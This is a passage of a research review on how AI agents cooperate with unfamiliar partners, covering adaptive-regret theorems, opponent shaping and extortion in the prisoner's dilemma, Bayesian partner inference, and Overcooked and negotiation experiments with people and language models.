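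A cooperative partner would rarely be so unforgiving, so Loftin and Oliehoek turned to partners who always give Alice another chance. Earlier algorithms could guarantee no adaptive regret if some fixed trial period was always long enough to show what an expert would earn. That assumption fails if Bob uses fictitious play, which in the two-plan game means choosing whichever plan Alice has chosen more often. After 100 rounds of A, she has to play B more than 100 times before he follows, and after 1,000 rounds, more than 1,000 times. Any trial of fixed length eventually becomes too short, and B looks worthless even though Bob would have switched to it after a longer trial. One algorithm allows the necessary trial to grow, but only more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played, and here it grows in proportion to that number.

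They therefore assumed only that Bob is open-ended, which means that if Alice commits to an expert forever, her long-run average is the same whatever happened before. Fictitious play passes this test in every fully cooperative game, with fixed actions as the experts. Theorem 4.7 shows that the assumption is too weak. In a coordination game with N plans, where N is at least 3, for every learning algorithm and every δ between 0 and (N − 2)/N there is an open-ended Bob with whom Alice's adaptive regret is at least

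½ [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²

Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the bound is about 0.06 for three plans and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of plans grows. Alice could earn at most 1.

The proof constructs Bob's strategy from Alice's algorithm. If the algorithm eventually settles on one plan, Bob chooses at random until it has almost certainly settled. At least one plan is unlikely to be the one Alice settled on, and from then on Bob matches her only if she plays that plan. With ten plans, she usually scores 0.1 per round when she could have scored 1.

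If the algorithm never stops exploring, Bob calculates how long Alice will probably stay with her current plan. He chooses at random until she has almost certainly moved on, and joins her only if she stays longer than that. Any plan would have earned 1 if she had kept to it, but she almost never stays long enough to find out. If chance determines whether the algorithm settles or keeps exploring, Bob uses whichever of the two methods leaves Alice worse off. Combining them gives the bound in the theorem.

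The theorem covers every rule for choosing an action based on the history of play, so it applies to an agent with an explicit partner model, an agent trained with a million partners, and any combination of the two. Neither approach can therefore guarantee cooperation with every forgiving partner, and any guarantee has to depend on assumptions about what partners are like.

However, this is a worst-case result. Each algorithm has some partner who defeats it, but that partner has to know the algorithm and use that knowledge to avoid cooperating, even though this lowers his own payoff. For algorithms that may either settle or explore, this partner may even follow a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could avoid regret with every computable open-ended partner.

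### Assuming that the partner adapts for a reason

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two ways to exclude such partners. The first, computational rationality, assumes that Bob plays the simplest best response to his beliefs about Alice. If Bob is sure that Alice always plays a₁, a grim trigger earns no more than always playing b₁ and is more complicated, so he wouldn't use it. If he thinks she is equally likely to always play a₁ or always play a₂, adapting to her is worth the extra complexity.

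The second assumption is a cognitive hierarchy for repeated games. Level-0 partners never adapt, level-1 partners adapt but expect the other player to stay the same, and higher-level partners reason about a player who is adapting too. Alice would assume that Bob's level is below some limit. Loftin and Oliehoek offered no algorithm with a guarantee under either assumption and left finding one to later work.

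Both ideas resemble Norman's reply to Nachbar, because they rule out partners whose behaviour doesn't serve their own goals. They are also the kind of explicit assumption about how partners reason that population training is meant to avoid. A designer could also apply them to a training population by including partners who learn during the game and leaving out those who adapt in ways that help nobody.

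### Partners who gain by not cooperating

When players' interests partly conflict, a partner may know exactly how to cooperate and still prefer not to. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the agent's payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both earn 0 when they could have earned 1 each by cooperating. If the game is repeated endlessly, cooperation can be an equilibrium, for example when both players use tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move. But agents that learn independently rarely reach a cooperative equilibrium.

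A simplified version shows why. Suppose the partner cooperates in a fraction c of rounds. The agent returns each act of cooperation in the next round with probability r, and otherwise defects. Their average payoffs are then

partner: (2r − 1)c

agent: (2 − r)c

An agent that treats c as fixed earns more by lowering r. But once r falls below ½, the partner loses by cooperating and learns to stop, and both end up at 0. Predicting the partner's current behaviour perfectly wouldn't prevent this, because the agent also has to predict how its own behaviour will affect what the partner learns. Researchers call the deliberate use of this influence opponent shaping.

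In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and J₁ and J₂ the players' separate rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase J₁(θ₁, θ₂). In its simplest form, LOLA adjusts θ₁ to increase

J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + α ∂J₂/∂θ₂)

The added term is the learning step that the partner would take next, which depends on θ₁ and has step size α. In the simplified dilemma, that step changes c by α(2r − 1). With c = 0.2, r = 0.5 and α = 0.1, an ordinary agent's reward falls by 0.2 per unit increase in r, while the learning-aware agent's rises by 0.1, so the ordinary agent learns to return less and the learning-aware agent learns to return more.

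LOLA requires access to the partner's parameters and learning rule. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removes both requirements. Its agent plays a long series of games with a partner that updates its policy between games. The agent keeps the whole series in memory and is trained to maximize its total reward across the series, so the partner's learning becomes part of the environment that the agent can influence. Because the partner learns from many parallel games, the method credits each of the agent's actions with later rewards in all of them.

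The agents trained by Meulemans and colleagues first learned extortion, by playing with naive learners, which treat other agents as fixed. In the simplified dilemma, an agent with r = 0.6 gives its partner 0.2 for always cooperating and nothing for defecting, so the partner learns to always cooperate and the agent gets 1.4. When two extortionate agents were then trained with each other, both became cooperative because each now had a partner that rewarded cooperation.

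Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents ended in mutual defection, because no agent in them could observe another learning. The agents also learned to cooperate in a small video game in which two players pick apples but have to clean a river to keep the apples growing. They shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by earlier methods, and less often fired the beam that freezes the other player.

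### Cooperation without a model of the partner's learning

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that training with varied partners can be enough for cooperation. Their agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The partner is another learning agent in half of the training games and follows a fixed rule in the other half. Each rule is a set of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents aren't told which kind of partner they have.

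Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One is a standard form of reinforcement learning with no explicit partner model. The other trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours the actions that do best. Neither method assumes anything about how partners learn, and agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other.

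To explain this, Weis and colleagues repeated the process one stage at a time. An agent trained only with the fixed rules learned to work out its partner's rule during a game and respond to it. They froze this agent and trained a new one with it, and the new one learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt. Two extortionate agents then pushed each other towards cooperation, though with the standard method some pairs later went back to defecting.

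Surprisingly, the agents ended up defecting when they were told at the start of each game what kind of partner they had, including the partner's exact rule if it followed a fixed one. They also defected when they trained only with another learning agent. An agent that already knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, so its partner can't gain by influencing it. If the game had a shared reward, knowing the partner's type could only have helped.

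This is good evidence that training with a population of partners can produce cooperation without modelling how those partners learn. But it comes from a single game with two actions, and all the cooperating agents had trained in the same way. The mechanism also gives little reason to expect cooperation with people, because someone who adapts during a game resembles the agents that these methods learn to extort. Neither study tested its agents with people.

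### Negotiating with people

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) tests its method in a game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 to each. They take turns proposing a split, for up to ten turns in total, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

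The system both trains with many partners and models its partner explicitly. It builds a population of policies step by step. At each step, it uses game-theoretic rules to mix the existing policies, trains a best response to the mixture, and adds that response to the population. During a negotiation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to infer which policy in the population its partner is following, and a neural network to guess the partner's private values. It searches ahead before choosing an offer.

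The search can aim for the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' gains compared with no deal. A split that gives each player a gain of 6 has a product of 36, while one that gives them gains of 9 and 3 has a product of 27, although both add up to 12.

Li and colleagues trained over 100 agents of this kind and chose four of them, plus one trained by ordinary self-play without search. They recruited people online and paid them for each point. These are the average scores from 547 games between people and agents and 483 games between people:

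| Partner | Goal of the agent's search | Person | Agent | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | No search | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive agent 1 | Own reward, less a penalty for inequality | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive agent 2 | Own reward | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative agent | Nash product | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair agent | Nash product | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |
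| Another person | | 6.93 | | 6.93 |

When a person played with the fair agent, their average score differed from that of two people playing together by an amount that could be due to chance. People earned more with the fair agent than with any other agent, but the fair agent earned less than the self-play agent did, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Whether that counts as better play depends on whose interests the agent is meant to serve.

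The two competitive agents also came from a population with similar mixing rules and inferred their partner's policy during play, but they had the two lowest joint scores. This suggests that the goal of the search mattered more than the population or the inference, although the agents also differed in other ways. Li and colleagues did not test people with an agent that lacked only the inference.

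The inference also assumes that the partner has committed to one policy from the population. A person almost certainly hasn't, so the agent's belief contains no grain of truth. Each person played each agent only once, for at most ten turns, so there was little time for that mistake to matter or for either side to learn much about the other.

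## Whether population training already produces a partner model

Li and colleagues' negotiation agent infers which policy its partner is following because its designers programmed it to. An agent that remembers the game so far could also learn to do this from its training partners. If it does, population training and explicit partner modelling are two ways of building a partner model, and the question is which works better in practice.

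### Why the best agent with memory acts like a Bayesian

Suppose an agent trains with K frozen partners and meets partner k in a fraction w_k of its games. Its policy can depend on the whole history h of the game. Among all the training games that reach a particular history, the fraction in which the partner is number k is

P(k | h) ∝ w_k × ρ_k(b₁) × ρ_k(b₂) × …

where b₁, b₂ and so on are the partner's actions, and ρ_k(b) is the probability that partner k would take action b in the situation it faced. The agent's own choices also affect which histories occur, but they depend only on what it has seen, so they cancel out.

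This is Bayes' rule with the training population as the prior. The agent's average score is highest if, at every history, it takes the action that earns the most on average across the games that reach that history. An agent that has memory and is trained to the optimum therefore acts as if it started with the belief w_k, updated it after every action, and played a best response to the updated belief, even if it never calculates any of these probabilities.

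In the kitchen game, suppose half the training partners are reliable and serve 95% of the time, while the other half are unreliable and serve 20% of the time. The agent sees what its partner did in each round, whatever it did itself. A random partner serves 57.5% of the time, so the best fixed policy is to work alone for 0.6 per round. An agent with memory can do better:

| What the agent has seen | Chance the partner is reliable | Chance it serves next | Best response |
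|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 57.5% | Alone |
| One serve | 83% | 82% | Rely |
| One idle round | 6% | 24% | Alone |
| One serve, one idle round | 23% | 37% | Alone |
| Two serves, one idle round | 59% | 64% | Rely |

An agent that knew its partner's type from the start would average 0.775. The agent with memory earns 0.6 in the first round and 0.73 in the second, and averages about 0.75 over ten rounds. It gets most of the benefit of knowing the type, although it was given no information about types.

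The mix of partners in training determines how much evidence the agent needs. If 99 in every 100 training partners were reliable, the agent would rely on its partner from the start and keep doing so after one idle round, because it would still estimate an 86% chance that the partner was reliable. It would work alone only after a second idle round.

Optimal training would also teach the agent to experiment. If the agent could see whether its partner served only by relying on it, relying in the first round would lose 0.025 on average but raise the expected payoff in the second round by 0.126.

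All this assumes that the agent has a memory, that training reaches the optimum, and that the new partner behaves like a member of the training population. Training does not reward the agent for acting sensibly after a history that none of its training partners could have produced.

### Partner models that nobody designed

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for partner models inside agents trained to play Overcooked. Each agent was a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers called a hidden state from one step to the next. It learned only from the game's rewards, with no separate goal of predicting or identifying its partner.

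The partners could prepare ingredients or serve soup, and they differed in how long they had to wait between actions in each job. The agent could use an extra action to tell its partner which job to do. To do well, the agent had to find out which job suited the partner. The test partners had new combinations of waiting times, though two of the five test values had also occurred in training.

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One had no memory, one had trained with a single partner, and one had trained with the full range of partners but couldn't choose their jobs. The main agent delivered more soup than the agent without memory and the agent with one training partner. It also gave its partners more of the work they were fastest at.

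To find out what the agents remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the partner's speed from the agent's hidden state. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three agents with memory. It was highest for the main agent and lowest for the agent that couldn't choose its partner's job, even though that agent had met many more partners than the one trained with a single partner.

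This fits the Bayesian argument. An agent gains nothing from learning a partner's speed if the best response is the same at every speed, just as it gains nothing in the kitchen game from distinguishing a partner who serves 75% of the time from one who serves 95% of the time. Mon-Williams and colleagues saw the same effect when they made the agent itself faster. It needed its partner less and settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities.

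A probe can show that an agent has information without showing that the agent uses it. The probes could partly read the partner's speed even from the agent trained with one partner, which had never needed that information. The main agent's hidden state may also record the orders it has given, which reflect the partner's speed. The main agent's choice of jobs is therefore better evidence of adaptation than the probes are. But Mon-Williams and colleagues kept only the best of five training runs for each layout, so the study shows that a partner model can emerge but provides little evidence of how often it does.

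They also trained "blind" agents, which could sense only their own position, direction and held item. Their partners prepared onions with varying amounts of random error. With new partners, the blind agent trained on a range of partners averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. The low score without memory is weak evidence of partner modelling, because a blind agent without memory can't keep track of the kitchen either. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 shows that varied partners help, but an agent could achieve some of that gain with a cautious policy that works with everyone.

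### Methods that write the inference in

Researchers in ad hoc teamwork were programming this kind of belief long before anyone looked for it in trained networks. Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proposed in 2013, combines Harsanyi's idea that each player has a hidden type with Bellman's method of planning ahead. It gives each of the agent's actions a the value

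Σ_k P(k | h) Σ_b ρ_k(b) Q(a, b)

where Q(a, b) is the reward the agent can expect, now and later, if it takes action a while the partner takes action b. The agent then picks the action with the highest value. Designers supply the types, and the program does the updating that a population-trained agent would have to learn.

PLASTIC (Barrett and colleagues, 2017) also updates a belief over known types, then uses a policy prepared for the likely type. It requires access to the full state of the game and its teammates' actions. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) removed both requirements by training a recurrent network to identify the team from the agent's own limited observations. The experiments used games with up to about a million states, but only known teams.

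Their agent mixes its prepared policies in proportion to its belief, which isn't quite a best response. After one serve in the kitchen game, a mixing agent would rely on its partner 83% of the time and earn 0.78, while always relying would earn 0.82.

Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, compared several ways of identifying a partner in Overcooked. There were five known types, such as a partner who concentrates on filling pots and one who concentrates on fetching plates. The agent watched its partner for 20 steps, named a type, and switched to the policy trained for it. One version gave the language model GPT-5 a summary of how each type usually behaves, and another added examples from recorded games. PLASTIC and a simple statistical classifier, logistic regression, were the main alternatives. The table gives the share of partners each method identified correctly, followed by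 the average reward:

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the type | 188 | 272 | 188 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| PLASTIC | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
| GPT-5, summary only | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| GPT-5 with examples | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
| Same policy for everyone | 46 | 190 | 44 |

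Knowing the partner's type increased reward greatly in two of the layouts, but better identification didn't always bring more reward. In Asymmetric Advantages, GPT-5 with examples identified the type correctly more often than PLASTIC but earned less reward, and it did no better than an agent that never adapted. In Coordination Ring, PLASTIC was wrong about 42% of partners yet earned almost as much as GPT-5 with examples. Some mistakes reduce reward only slightly because two types call for similar responses.

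The "same policy for everyone" in this comparison was a response to one default partner. Wallace and colleagues didn't test an agent with memory that had trained with all five types, so the results don't show whether such an agent would need a separate classifier.

### Learning the types from a population

Newer hybrids get their types from a training population instead of a designer's list. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses a signalling game to explain why the inference is kept separate. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, using a code that depends on her training run. Bob can guess the number, for 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0. He then sees the true number.

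Bob needs very little information to do well. He can pass the first time he sees each of three letters, learn what each one means, and work out the fourth by elimination. This earns him about 13 points on average with any of the 24 fixed codes that give each number its own letter. Yet a single Bob trained with a large pool of Alices tended towards one compromise policy. He did about as well as the hybrid when the pool was small, but the hybrid did better than him as the pool grew.

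The hybrid, called TBS, groups the training partners by how well they play together and trains a specialist response for each group. It measures how alike two partners are by dividing their cross-play score by their self-play score. During a game, neural networks predict the partner's next task, such as picking up an onion, and the agent uses these predictions to decide which group the partner most resembles. The agent can change specialists at every step.

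In Overcooked, TBS matched or beat a single best response in six of seven layouts when the agents saw the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they didn't. In Counter Circuit, both methods improved as the pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, but TBS improved more. So explicit inference can help an agent benefit more from a large population.

Unlike TBS, a baseline called CBPR computes its belief with Bayes' rule. CBPR was at least as good as TBS at picking the action that the partner's original training companion would have taken, but TBS scored higher on average. This suggests that the separate specialists matter as well as the method of choosing between them. All the test partners came from the same training method as the pool, with new private rewards, so the test shows little about other kinds of partner.

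*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) goes further by generating its training partners. Its method, TALENTS, uses a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress recorded behaviour into eight numbers and predict a player's next 50 actions from them. TALENTS then groups similar sets of numbers into clusters and generates practice partners from each cluster. During training, the agent receives its partner's cluster as an input, but in a real game it has to infer the cluster.

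A useful comparison is GAMMA, the generative method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, because it also trains with generated partners but doesn't sort them into types. These are the scores with unfamiliar partners when all methods started from a population with varied preferences:

| Layout | Best response to the population | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 470 | 574 | 842 |
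| Hallway | 454 | 513 | 643 |
| Forced Coordination | 79 | 48 | 57 |
| Ring | 640 | 388 | 648 |

TALENTS clearly beat GAMMA in Open and Ring, which supports identifying the partner's type. But in Ring, the plain best response did as well as TALENTS. The plain best response also had the highest average in Forced Coordination, perhaps because many of the generated partners never helped, so the other agents had few successes to learn from.

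The training population also affected the scores. The test partners had varied preferences, so the Fictitious Co-Play and Maximum Entropy populations resembled them less. In Ring, the plain best response fell to 289 with the Fictitious Co-Play population and 336 with the Maximum Entropy one, while TALENTS lost much less, scoring 596 and 568.

The researchers also had 119 people each play a four-minute game with each of the three agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two. In a preliminary comparison with other programs as partners, TALENTS averaged 606. E3T, which trains by self-play with a module that predicts its partner's actions, averaged 549, and the plain best response averaged 344. An agent may therefore get some of the benefit of partner modelling without training with a population.

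Neither the TBS paper nor the TALENTS paper describes a memory for the plain best-response agent. If it has none, it can react to the current state of the kitchen but can't learn from what its partner did earlier. The comparisons support adding inference to an agent without memory, but they don't show whether an agent with memory would have learned to make that inference on its own, given enough training.

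### Partners who change during the game

If no training partner ever changes, the agent learns to treat old evidence as permanently valid. If a partner served ten times in a row and then went idle, the kitchen agent trained with two equally common partner types would keep relying on that partner until after the sixth idle round.

TALENTS handles this with a rule called fixed share. After each update of the K types' weights, it takes a fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among them:

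new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α/K

If the kitchen agent updates by Bayes' rule and α is 0.1, it stops relying on its partner after one idle round, but it also works alone for a round whenever a reliable partner happens to idle. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without sharing kept its old belief and earned less in the second half.

Training with a population can produce the same flexibility if the partners' abilities sometimes change during a game. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained another agent with a partner that switched abilities partway through half the games. They then tested it with a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and swapped these abilities after 300 of the 600 steps. The rate of soup delivery recovered in all three layouts tested, and the agent moved its partner from preparing to serving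 without a programmed rule for handling the change.

The explicit rule is easier to adjust. Designers can raise α or change the starting weights without retraining the agent's responses, whereas a population-trained agent's expectations are built into its network.

### When a partner model makes things worse

An explicit model learned from a population can fail outside that population. In *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* (2025), Jing, Li and colleagues trained five kinds of agent in a foraging game, a pursuit game and Overcooked. Four had opponent models, and the fifth imitated good responses to the training partners without any information about which partner it had.

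Three of the opponent models, taken from earlier work, did better than the imitator during training but often worse with unseen partners. A misleading description of a partner can evidently be worse than none, because the agent has learned to rely on the description and an unfamiliar partner can produce one that it never saw in training. Jing and colleagues' own model, a transformer that reads the partner's recent actions, consistently beat the imitator.

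Their main proposal was to let the population grow. In each of 25 rounds, they trained six policies to be strong and to behave differently from one another. They then selected 30 of the 150 policies, spaced evenly from weak to strong. Agents trained with these partners generally did better with unseen ones than agents trained with 30 scripts or 30 self-play policies. Agents trained with more partners also generally did better with unseen ones, though some of the older models got worse in the pursuit game. A better population therefore helps explicit partner models as well as agents without them.

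### Learning to adapt from recorded games

An agent could also learn to adapt from records of other agents' games. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tests this in OvercookedV2 using in-context learning, in which a network changes its behaviour in response to what it has just seen while its parameters stay fixed. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer on records of agents improving from beginner to expert with a partner. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict an expert's action from examples of earlier play.

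The records covered 80 trained partners and about 150 million steps. On the benchmark, agents playing with scripted partners in familiar kitchens improved almost not at all from one game to the next. Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer 7.4, the same as random play. Larger networks helped modestly, but neither longer histories nor access to the partner's actions reliably fixed the problem.

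Learning to copy actions isn't the only cause of the low scores, because a third method that learned from the same records but aimed directly at higher reward averaged 8.3. In the benchmark, the failure also persisted with unfamiliar partners trained like those in the records, so the scripted partners' unusual behaviour doesn't fully explain it.

However, several of the kitchens were poor tests of adaptation. In four of the six, the most capable scripted partner scored 35 to 40 points even when the agent acted at random, so the partner was doing nearly all the work. With the two least capable partners, both transformers scored zero in those kitchens. An agent that contributes nothing can't show that it has identified its partner, and it may never have learned to cook.

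An agent trained on the records may also learn the wrong thing, because most of the improvement in them probably comes from a beginner learning to cook over millions of steps rather than from an experienced cook getting to know a partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents instead trained by playing, with a new partner in each game and a reward for adapting to it. Their success is compatible with the benchmark's failure because the Bayesian argument applies to an agent that has learned the best response to its population, and doesn't imply that every network with a long memory will learn to adapt.

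### Language models as partners

Language models can also ask their partners what they mean, which makes some problems much easier. In the two-plan game, one message, "I will play A", is enough to coordinate if the partner understands and believes it.

In the maze experiments, Davidson and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how the conversation began. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its coordinates, stating the starting position and asking for the information it lacked. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained its symbols but did not propose a way to describe positions. Across many conversations, pairs that established shared meanings more carefully got further through the maze, even after the researchers controlled for model family and route length.

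When models of different strength worked together, the result depended on which one went first. Davidson and colleagues therefore had a stronger model take the opening turns before handing over to a weaker one. This recovered much of the performance that models lost by working together instead of alone. The weaker model could follow a convention that it had failed to set up. Similarly, a written description of the conventions nearly doubled DeepSeek-R1's score in two-player Hanabi.

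These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist. The agents in these experiments could also agree on a convention openly, whereas an Overcooked agent that can't exchange messages has to infer its partner's plan from the partner's actions.

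## How much data each approach needs

Working out a partner's plan takes evidence, and Mahlau and colleagues see the amount of evidence as a reason to prefer game theory. Many earlier opponent models are neural networks or imitations of experts. Mahlau and colleagues argue that these fail with strangers "because they require a lot of data to train the opponent model", whereas an agent can estimate a single temperature during one game. Whether the comparison is fair depends on which data one counts, because an agent can draw on four kinds:

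- knowledge of the game, such as its rules or a simulator that predicts what each action will do;
- simulated play, in which programs practise with each other;
- recordings of real partners, usually people playing with people;
- observations of the present partner during the game itself.

Simulated play is by far the easiest data to collect. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trains agents in randomly generated kitchens with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play. Each agent practises for 3 billion steps, equivalent to 7.5 million standard games of Overcooked, in about a day. That is more than 160,000 simulated steps for every step Carroll and colleagues recorded of people playing in one kitchen layout. Observations of the current partner are the scarcest data, because a standard game has only 400 steps and the agent has to play without knowing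 its partner until it has learned enough.

The table shows what the main approaches in Overcooked use to prepare an agent. It leaves out recordings that researchers used only for testing.

| Approach | Knowledge of the game | Simulated play | Recordings of people | Observations of the present partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross | A simulator it can search | 48 hours on two graphics cards | None | 20 to 30 steps |
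| Fictitious Co-Play | A simulator to practise in | 32 self-play runs, then the final agent | None | None required |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | A simulator and a list of game events | A final pool of 36 partners | None | None required |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | A simulator and a generator of kitchens | 6 partners with their checkpoints, 3 billion steps per agent | None | Used throughout the game |
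| TALENTS | A simulator to practise in | 8 or 24 partners, then 28 to 30 hours of training | None | Used at every step |
| Carroll and colleagues' agent | A simulator to practise in | Practice with a model of people | Half of 12 to 17 games per layout | None required |

### Whether learned models need too much data

The claim holds for a network that has to learn a partner's behaviour from scratch while playing with them. Carroll and colleagues' behaviour-cloned model of people has about 8,700 adjustable weights, which is tiny by current standards, yet it was trained on roughly 15,000 recorded actions per layout. A single partner would have to play 38 games to supply that many actions. Even with that much data, the model was very poor in two of the five layouts.

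But a network can also learn about partners in general before it is paired with a particular one. TALENTS learns clusters of behaviour from simulated play, then needs few observations to identify which cluster fits the partner. If there are K equally likely types, and each observation favours the right type over a wrong one by an average of d in log-likelihood, the right type stands out after roughly ln(K)/d observations. Increasing K from 8 to 1,000 multiplies that number by only about 3.3.

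*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* gives a guarantee of this kind for partners who change. If a partner goes through m strategies in T steps, the agent's total prediction loss exceeds that of someone who always knew the best-fitting cluster by an amount that grows no faster than

√( T m (ln K + ln(T/m)) )

The paper concludes that with a completely new partner, the agent will do no worse than if it played the best response to the most similar known strategy. This doesn't follow from the mathematics, because the guarantee only covers predicting the partner's actions, and the best response to the cluster that predicts them best may still be the wrong response to the partner.

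Cross-Environment Co-Play uses no list of types. While its agent learns to cook, its network also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen, which partly depends on the partner's actions. A simple classifier could predict from the network's memory whether a simulated partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. The agent also acted on this information. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained and likely to add another, but with a weak partner it walked to a different pot and completed a soup there. This resembles how Albatross uses its temperature, although the network was not explicitly trained to estimate skill.

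The network predicted people's movements better than chance, although it was trained without any data from human play. Its skill estimates only loosely matched people's self-reported experience, so these results are modest evidence that what it learned carries over to people.

Learned models can therefore work with few observations of the present partner. They need a lot of simulated play, but so does Albatross, whose proxy and response models are both neural networks. Mahlau and colleagues' Overcooked experiments didn't include any of the models they criticize for needing a lot of data, so the experiments don't test that claim directly. The temperature's advantage is that its meaning is fixed in advance, so the agent doesn't have to learn from examples how partners differ. But if partners differ in a way the temperature doesn't capture, no amount of simulated play will correct the assumption.

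### Faster estimates and larger errors

Suppose a kitchen has ten kinds of job, all equally common, and the partner does 75% of them overall. An agent could estimate one reliability for the partner, or a separate reliability for each kind of job. Let s be the standard deviation of the partner's true reliability across the ten jobs, and let v be the average of p(1 − p), where p is the reliability at each job. After n observations spread evenly over the jobs, the expected squared errors are

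one estimate: s² + v/n

ten estimates: 10v/n

The single estimate uses every observation, so its random error is small from the start, but the s² never goes away. With ten estimates, each uses only a tenth of the observations, and the error shrinks towards zero. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for a partner who is about equally good at every job (s = 0.1) and for one with clear strengths and weaknesses (s = 0.3):

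| Observations | Even partner, one estimate | Even partner, ten estimates | Uneven partner, one estimate | Uneven partner, ten estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 | 24 | 31 | 18 |
| 160 | 11 | 11 | 30 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 3 |

With the even partner, the single estimate is better for the first 160 observations, which could be the whole encounter. With the uneven partner, it is already worse after ten. So Mahlau and colleagues are right that a simple model suits short games, provided partners vary mostly along the one dimension the model measures.

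An estimate can settle quickly even when the model is wrong. The single estimate for the uneven partner hardly changes after 30 observations, and it is still wrong by 30 points. Albatross's estimate of the human proxy's temperature also settles within 30 steps, which shows that there is enough data to fit the model, but the model may still describe the proxy poorly.

An agent can work between the two extremes by starting with ten estimates near the average for earlier partners and adjusting each one as evidence accumulates. The starting values let it use information from recordings or simulated play in a game that leaves little time to gather more. The Boltzmann policy distribution does this with whole policies, and TALENTS does it with clusters. How well this works depends on how closely the earlier partners resemble the new one.

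### Learning from recordings of people

Recording people is the most direct way to get suitable starting values. Carroll and colleagues collected games on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game was meant to last about 1,200 steps, and 12 to 17 games per layout remained after they removed unfinished and very poor ones. They cloned a model from half of these games, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with that model as its partner.

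This small dataset was enough to train an agent that cooperated better than agents that had never trained with a model of people. When paired with a human proxy, the new agent did much better than a self-play agent and an agent from a group trained together. Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one of the three agents. Those with the new agent scored higher than those with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or the agent from the group (p < 0.01). The new agent was the best partner in three layouts and about level with the best in the other two.

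The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the proxy couldn't do. They also considered whether the new agent had benefited simply from seeing more varied situations, since a cloned player acts more randomly than a self-play agent. They thought this unlikely, but Gessler and colleagues' later experiment with saved states makes it more plausible.

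In another of their experiments, they tested a program in two layouts that plans its moves using a model of its partner. The program did well when it had the exact model that controlled its partner, but it got stuck in loops when it had the model trained on the other half of the recordings. Both models came from the same group of players in the same kitchen. The agent trained by reinforcement learning used an equally imperfect model but coped much better, so the effect of a model's errors depends partly on how the agent uses the model.

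Recordings have drawbacks besides their small number. Carroll and colleagues removed games that scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), which kept 28 to 31 games in each of its new layouts, also removed games whose players seemed not to be engaged. Filtering makes the data cleaner, but it discards the partners with whom an agent most needs to know when to work alone. Clones also don't show the full range of ways people divide the cooking and the deliveries, as Yu and colleagues found.

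Both studies also trained a separate model for each layout. At Carroll and colleagues' rate, covering another 100 layouts would take about 1,500 more games.

### Generating partners instead of recording them

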